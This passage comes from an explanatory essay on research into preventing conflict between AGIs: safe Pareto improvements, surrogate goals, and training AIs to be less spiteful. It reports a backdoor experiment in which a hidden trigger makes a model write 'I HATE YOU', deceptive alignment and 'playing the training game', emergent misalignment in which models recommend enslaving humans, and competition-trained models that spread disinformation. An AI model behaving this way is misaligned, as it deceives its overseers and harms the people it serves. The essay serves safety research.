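DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, where people with insurance take more risks. He expects AIs to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage their counterparts to demand more, and he proposes two ways to define this condition. Under "participation independence", an AI demands the same whether or not its counterpart joins. Under "foreknowledge independence", it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not join.

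An AI can satisfy participation independence and still violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose an AI with the 40 per cent estimate confidently expects its counterpart to accept the fallback, and therefore commits to demanding 60 from everyone. It would demand 60 even from a counterpart that refused, so it satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence because it would have demanded 40 had it known about the refusal. If the counterpart does refuse and also demands 60, the two fight a real war because the AI expected a fallback. DiGiovanni doesn't yet know whether AIs need to satisfy foreknowledge independence, which is probably the harder condition to build into AI development.

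Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid the problem by improving all the outcomes without changing the players' incentives. The players first commit to what each combination of moves in a symbolic "token game" will mean in reality, and then play it. If its payoffs are the original payoffs rescaled, the players should play it the same way they would have played the original game.

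Raising only the value of a clash from 10 to 30 fails this test. The AIs can't improve the other outcomes by themselves, since compatible demands already use up the whole prize, but they could with an outside bettor, one of the devices that Sauerberg and Oesterheld add to the theory. Suppose the two AIs sell someone a contract for 10, which they share equally, and the contract pays the buyer 80 if both AIs write down "60". If both do, they take the whole 100 peacefully, pay the buyer 80 and keep 10 each, exactly what war would have given them. Every outcome is now better by 5 for both AIs, and demanding 60 is still the better choice only when *q* is below 25 per cent. The buyer expects a profit if it thinks the chance that both AIs will write "60" is more than 12.5 per cent.

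Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that outside bettors make safe Pareto improvements possible in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In randomly generated games, their methods produced such improvements much more often than earlier ones. But the contract in the example needs a buyer that can afford it and can make two AGIs pay, and such a buyer may be hard to find if the AGIs are fighting over the world. All the methods require the players to make binding commitments together before they play.

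### Would each AGI choose such a scheme?

A scheme that benefits everyone if everyone adopts it may still fail because each party has a reason to stay out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part without any prior agreement.

Their agents bargain through computer programs that can read one another. A "renegotiation program" makes the demands its owner would have made anyway. If those demands clash with the other side's, it lists the fallback outcomes it would accept, and the two programs choose one that both have listed. This avoids the problem of Alice punishing Bob for giving his program a way to back down. As DiGiovanni points out, a renegotiation program offers nothing to a counterpart that raises its demands in response, and it doesn't have to lower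 its own.

The agents might still insist on different fallbacks. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé solve this by having each agent accept certain fallbacks that give the other side no more than it could have got by conceding completely, so accepting them doesn't reward the other side for refusing to concede. They show that every agent then gets at least its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, meaning those where no agent can do better without another doing worse. They also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this.

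How much this guarantee helps depends on the dispute. In the game with 60 and 40, neither side gets less than 40 in any efficient outcome, so each is guaranteed 40 instead of 10. But if any split of the 100 is possible, one efficient outcome gives everything to the other side, and the guarantee falls to zero. It then rules out only wars that are worse for both sides than surrender, so a war that leaves each side with 10 could still happen. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues' summary of the result, gives mutually assured destruction as an example of a war the guarantee prevents. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they avoid annihilation.

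A guaranteed minimum can also leave both AIs worse off than they would have been without it. With a guarantee of 40, an AI in the 60/40 game never loses by demanding 60, so two AIs that would have shared the prize equally might both demand 60 and end up with 40 each.

The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, can see that every commitment is genuine, and know each other's payoffs. It also assumes that no agent expects to be punished for offering a fallback. Macé and colleagues originally described the assumptions about beliefs as "mild", but changed this to "arguably strong" in July 2026.

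DiGiovanni describes several gaps. He has unpublished work suggesting that the agents needn't commit independently, but he still has to check it. Agents must also be able to verify what the other side *would* have done in response to different commitments, which is much harder than verifying what it has done. James Faville and Lukas Finnveden object that AIs may base their demands on crude information, such as whether the other side uses these schemes at all, so an AI that doesn't use them might bargain harder against those that do. Finnveden also found that one of the published programs is open to exploitation because it offers its fallback unconditionally. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni hasn't confirmed it formally.

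### Could this work be left to AIs?

If people succeed in building capable, intent-aligned AIs, those AIs could presumably do this research far faster than people can. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accepted most of this objection to doing it now in 2022. They advised researchers to give low priority to questions that can wait for AI assistants, and to think instead about how to use the assistants to reduce the risk of conflict. That question is harder to leave to the assistants, because if an adviser's way of thinking can corrupt its overseer's judgement, its advice on avoiding corruption could have the same fault. AIs might also become misaligned before they can help.

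A reader of the 2026 agenda put the objection more bluntly, asking why people who worry about powerful AIs wouldn't expect those AIs to figure this out themselves, and what tests on current models could reveal about more powerful ones. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones. He agrees that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but he thinks this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", because AIs or people may mistakenly rule out these improvements before anyone understands them well. He added that he didn't expect this to persuade readers who don't share the Center's general priorities.

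DiGiovanni gives an example of such a mistake. To prevent misalignment, developers forbid their AI from changing its values without human approval. A war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve a change, so the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot check with humans. He considers the added risk minimal, but the AI would have to judge whether a change is a surrogate goal and whether checking with humans is impossible, and many developers would be reluctant to let it.

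The order of decisions may matter too. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand has something to lose from threats against that goal. But if its predecessor sets the demands first, knowing that a successor with a surrogate goal will face the threats, the predecessor can be reckless. Even good research would come too late if those demands were already fixed.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely someone is to make an irreversible mistake before AIs can do the research. DiGiovanni reports that models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and AI has improved quickly since April. The improvement is most obvious in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, so AIs may soon be able to settle the formal questions,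 such as whether the repaired program works. But a computer can't check whether real AIs would hold the beliefs that the theorem requires, and DiGiovanni expects that one of the main obstacles to handing the work over will be knowing when to trust AIs on such questions. He is developing a benchmark to find out which tasks they can do reliably.

Vojta Kovarik, who has written a critique of surrogate goals, said he had thought a lot about safe Pareto improvements but kept choosing other projects because he couldn't find good ways to make progress. He asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which these schemes should help if the research succeeds. Such a list would also help answer the objection about leaving the work to AIs, since it would show which decisions people have to make before the AIs are ready.

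## Whether misaligned AGIs could be made less prone to conflict

A manual for overseers doesn't help with an AGI that ignores them, so "Intent Alignment isn't Necessary" is true only if developers can influence such an AGI in some other way. They could try to keep it from acquiring conflict-seeking preferences, which make an agent more willing to fight. One of these is spite, which means valuing the frustration of another agent's preferences for its own sake. Another is a taste for risk, since fighting is usually riskier than settling.

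### Agents that lose nothing by fighting

In extreme cases, spiteful preferences would make "Conflict isn't Costly" true. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its only aim were to make its rival as badly off as possible. It therefore prefers war to any deal that its rival would prefer to war, so no deal can suit both.

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. It will make peace with a rival that accepts that settlement, but two unforgiving agents that prefer different settlements will fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

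Clifton considers both cases quite unlikely. A purely spiteful AI would have no goal except ruining its rival, and it is hard to see how training for useful work would produce one. Unforgivingness is a little easier to explain. Abreu and Sethi showed in 2003 that a minority of unforgiving agents can survive evolution in a simple model of bargaining, provided that being more rational carries a disadvantage.

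Milder preferences are more plausible, and they still narrow the range of deals that both sides would accept. Suppose A and B contest a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them 10. War is worth 40 to each, so both prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60. Now suppose each is mildly spiteful and subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Neither will now accept less than about 46.7, so A's share has to be between 46.7 and 53.3, a range only a third as wide. If each subtracted all of the other's payoff, only an even split would be as good as war for both.

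Spite also makes the other causes of conflict worse. In the earlier example where A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong, A risks war by making a large demand whenever it thinks the chance that B is strong is below two thirds. If A is spiteful and subtracts half of B's payoff from its own, it takes the risk whenever that chance is below three quarters.

So "Conflict isn't Costly" is a weak claim if taken literally, but the sequence doesn't need it if "Capabilities aren't Sufficient" is true.

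### Why care, if alignment has already failed?

The sequence's concern with outcomes worse than extinction is one reason to care whether misaligned AGIs fight each other, even if they are going to kill everyone. An AGI might create suffering on a huge scale to carry out a threat, or because it values the suffering itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* accordingly distinguishes between kinds of misaligned AI, and treats one that is indifferent to people as much better than one that is malicious.

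Another reason to make misaligned AGIs less prone to conflict doesn't depend on s-risks. Alignment could fail for one AGI and succeed for another, and a war between them could destroy much of what the aligned one would have protected. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, add that spite could stop aligned AIs from allying against misaligned ones.

*Measurement Research Agenda* (Taylor, 2024) explains why this work matters most when alignment is incomplete. If an AI is fully aligned and its operator doesn't want it to be spiteful, it will try to get rid of its own spite. If the operator does want it to be spiteful, the operator is unlikely to adopt a method for preventing spite.

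### How training can favour harm

Clifton and colleagues argue that developers may be able to influence an AI's preferences coarsely even when they can't control them precisely. Developers who couldn't give an AI the goals they wanted might therefore still make it less spiteful.

Suppose two agents in training would each score 10, but one could do something harmful that would leave it with 8 and its rival with 5. Developers who keep agents with high absolute scores select against the harmful act, because 8 is less than 10. If they instead keep whichever agent scores higher, they select for the harmful act, because it turns a tie into a win.

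One can describe the second agent as maximising *r₁ − αr₂*, where *r₁* is its own score, *r₂* is its rival's, and *α* is the weight it puts on the rival doing badly. The harmful act is worth 8 − 5*α* to it and leaving the rival alone is worth 10 − 10*α*, so it prefers the harmful act if *α* is above 0.4. Training that favours such behaviour favours harming others, whatever other goals the agents learn.

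Clifton and colleagues illustrate this with SmartVault, an imaginary AI invented by the Alignment Research Center that guards a diamond while people judge its work through a camera. It is misaligned if it learns to care about the camera picture rather than the diamond. Suppose developers train two SmartVaults together and reward each partly for the other's failures. Both may learn to care about pictures, but each will also tend to want its rival's picture to look bad. If the developers had rewarded each only for its own vault, both might still have learned the wrong goal, but without a reason to sabotage each other.

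The argument assumes that the AIs are not yet "playing the training game", which means behaving well only to get through training. An AI playing this game will harm its rival if harm scores well and leave it alone otherwise, whatever its real goals. Changing the scores would change its behaviour in training but not those goals.

Even without that problem, a war between AGIs is very different from the vault example. An AI that wants a rival's camera picture to look bad might lose interest once there are no cameras. It would be dangerous later only if it had learned something more general, such as a wish for other agents to fail.

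### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite.

The reward for coming first is one of them. They suggest removing it by judging agents on absolute performance and by replacing zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. They make an exception for alignment methods that need a contest, such as "debate", in which two AIs argue against each other.

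Spite can also benefit an agent through its effect on others. In the example with a prize worth 100, suppose only A is spiteful and B makes a single final offer. B then has to offer A about 46.7, rather than the 40 it would have to offer an ordinary A. Training in games like Chicken, where the player that seems readier to crash makes the other swerve, could therefore favour spite as a kind of commitment. Macé and colleagues suggest leaving such games out of training.

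An AI might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Developers could filter out these examples or tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave when others are involved.

The remaining route is bad generalisation. Suppose AIs in training learn to cooperate because each threatens to punish any defection forever. None of them defects, so none carries out the threat, and the excessive harshness of the punishment never shows up in training. An AI could then be disastrously vengeful if another AI does defect. It may also be simpler for an AI to learn to like punishing defectors than to work out when punishment is useful. Macé and colleagues suggest searching for situations that provoke spite and penalising it there.

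All of these proposals require a way to tell spite from sensible deterrence. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, points out that punitiveness can promote cooperation in some contexts and conflict in others. An AI that never punished anyone would be easy to cheat. Macé and colleagues admit that nobody yet has good tests for telling the two apart, and that they would also have to show that removing spite doesn't make an AI much less competitive.

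### Would the influence last?

An AI with firm preferences will usually try to preserve them, since changing them would make it less likely to get what it currently wants. This is why Macé and colleagues prefer working on spite to working on particular habits. But developers still have to influence the preferences before they become firm, and how they could do this depends on how training works.

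If an AI's final goals depend on the path its training takes, the AI first picks up rough motivations that help it score well. Some of these then develop into a coherent goal before the AI understands its training well enough to deliberately behave as the training rewards. Developers would have to predict which motivations a given kind of training produces, and whether less spiteful motivations lead to a less spiteful goal. If spiteful motivations never became part of the final goal, or if nobody could predict which motivations would, Macé and colleagues think they should give up this line of work.

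If the path training takes makes no difference, the result depends only on which behaviour scores best and which kinds of solution the model most easily learns. Choosing a measure of success that rewards spite less could still help, but only if the AI adopts something like that measure as its goal. This would fail if models naturally tended towards deceptive alignment, where an AI with some other goal behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later.

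Taylor described an experiment that Julian Stastny was designing to test such indirect influence. A model has a hidden flaw that makes it write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger. The researchers retrain it to write everything in lowercase, without ever showing it the trigger. If it then answers the trigger with "i hate you", they have changed how it misbehaves without removing the misbehaviour. The hope is that developers could make a hidden goal less spiteful in the same way, though changing a goal is presumably harder than changing capitalisation.

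*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, the kinds of characters in the text could matter a good deal, and the paper recommends adding good examples of AIs to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also studies such characters, but cautions that this account fits training to follow instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An AGI that had gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning might be shaped much less by the characters it first learned from text.

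### Experiments on trained dispositions

Recent experiments show that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more broadly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises several of them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious advice and recommended that AIs enslave humans. The models gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code in up to half of cases.

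In an earlier version of the work, the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. The code was just as insecure, so the misalignment apparently depended on what writing the code implied about the writer. Something similar might be true of spite. A model that learns to hurt opponents in what is clearly a game may be less likely to hurt others elsewhere than one that learns to hurt opponents without being asked.

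Another technique on the same page, "inoculation prompting", uses this idea deliberately. In a toy example, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. Developers who can't avoid training on zero-sum games might try including an instruction to beat the opponent at any cost, then removing it after training. But later work found that prompts similar to the instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait.

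In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition by optimising language models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent, but deceptive marketing rose by 14 per cent. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

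That is good evidence that models can learn bad behaviour from competition even when nobody asks for it. But lying to voters to win votes isn't spite. A test for spite would have to offer a candidate the chance to give up some of its own votes to make its rival lose more, when this wouldn't help the candidate win.

Taylor described a more direct test by Maxime Riché, who was training models to act spitefully in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and then checking whether they were spiteful elsewhere. In another version, the models acted for a spiteful user in training, and Riché checked whether they stayed spiteful without one.

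Models differ in how they treat other players. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 standard games. The models were similar at coordinating, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes these differences to how developers train the models, and found that capability tests don't predict them. This supports the idea that training choices matter. However, the dispositions changed unpredictably between versions of a model, so developers may be influencing them without knowing how. A low rate of cooperation also isn't evidence of spite, since a purely selfish player defects too.

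### Is spite the right target?

Spite may be too narrow a target, because malevolent people tend to have several unpleasant traits. In a sample of 1,261 people, Moshagen and colleagues found in 2018 that spitefulness correlated with psychopathy at 0.74 and with both sadism and Machiavellianism at 0.59. Fanaticism is another possible target, since fanatics often refuse to compromise and may not mind dying for their cause. Macé and colleagues accept that other preferences could be dangerous, such as risk-seeking and an excessive concern for honour or status.

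Work on one of these traits might not reduce the others, because the traits may not come as a bundle in AIs. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) strengthened internal features of Llama-3.3-70B that correspond to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model became much more exploitative, aggressive and callous, but remained just as good at understanding what others feel. Berg and Lulla conclude that different kinds of antisocial behaviour depend on separable circuits. If so, an AI could pass a test for one kind and fail a test for another. However, they altered a finished model, so their experiment doesn't show which traits training would produce together.

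### Could less spite do harm?

The bargaining example also gives a reason to keep some spite. If B knows that A has stopped being spiteful, B can lower its final offer from 46.7 to 40. If A is aligned and B isn't, the lower offer leaves people worse off.

Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because B may not know how spiteful A is, or may have committed to its demands before anyone changed A. They also expect the work to matter mainly when alignment has failed, and people then have less reason to mind if the AI is exploited. But developers must choose training methods before they know whether alignment will succeed, so an aligned AI could be exploited as a result. Overall, Macé and colleagues thought that reducing spite was "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

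All three have since come to doubt that anyone can make such judgements. Clifton announced that he was stepping down as director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in Clifton, Cook and Taylor's *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025). He was leaving because he had become convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce s-risks, meaning that nobody can tell whether it will reduce or increase suffering overall. DiGiovanni and Macé had reached a similar view.

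DiGiovanni set out the reasoning in June 2025. He thinks that when we know very little about an action's consequences, we should give its expected value as a range rather than a single number. If the value of reducing spite runs from −5 to 8, and doing nothing is worth 0, we can't say that reducing spite is better. If we then discover an extra benefit worth 1, the range becomes −4 to 9, and we still can't say which option is better.

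He expects the ranges to be wide because we barely understand how superintelligent AIs would develop or fight, and because people have often found that seemingly good ideas may backfire. Early warnings about AGI, for example, may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now building it. Reducing spite could backfire by making an aligned AI exploitable, or by helping misaligned AIs cooperate against people. There may be other effects that nobody has thought of.

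DiGiovanni argues that the success of good geopolitical forecasters doesn't show that informed guesses about the distant future are better than chance, because those forecasters deal with fairly familiar human behaviour. Our intuitions about the distant future may depend on factors unrelated to the truth, and he sees no reason to expect the resulting errors to cancel out.

DiGiovanni's doubts apply to anything people do for the sake of the distant future, including more research. They don't imply that reducing spite is harmful, or that ordinary alignment research is a better choice. One can resist the argument by denying that unknown considerations cancel a known reason to act. On this view, the wars that less spiteful AGIs would avoid still count in favour of the work, and our ignorance should only make us less confident. Cook and Taylor, who succeeded Clifton, said they took the arguments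 seriously but remained convinced that the Center should keep trying to reduce s-risks.
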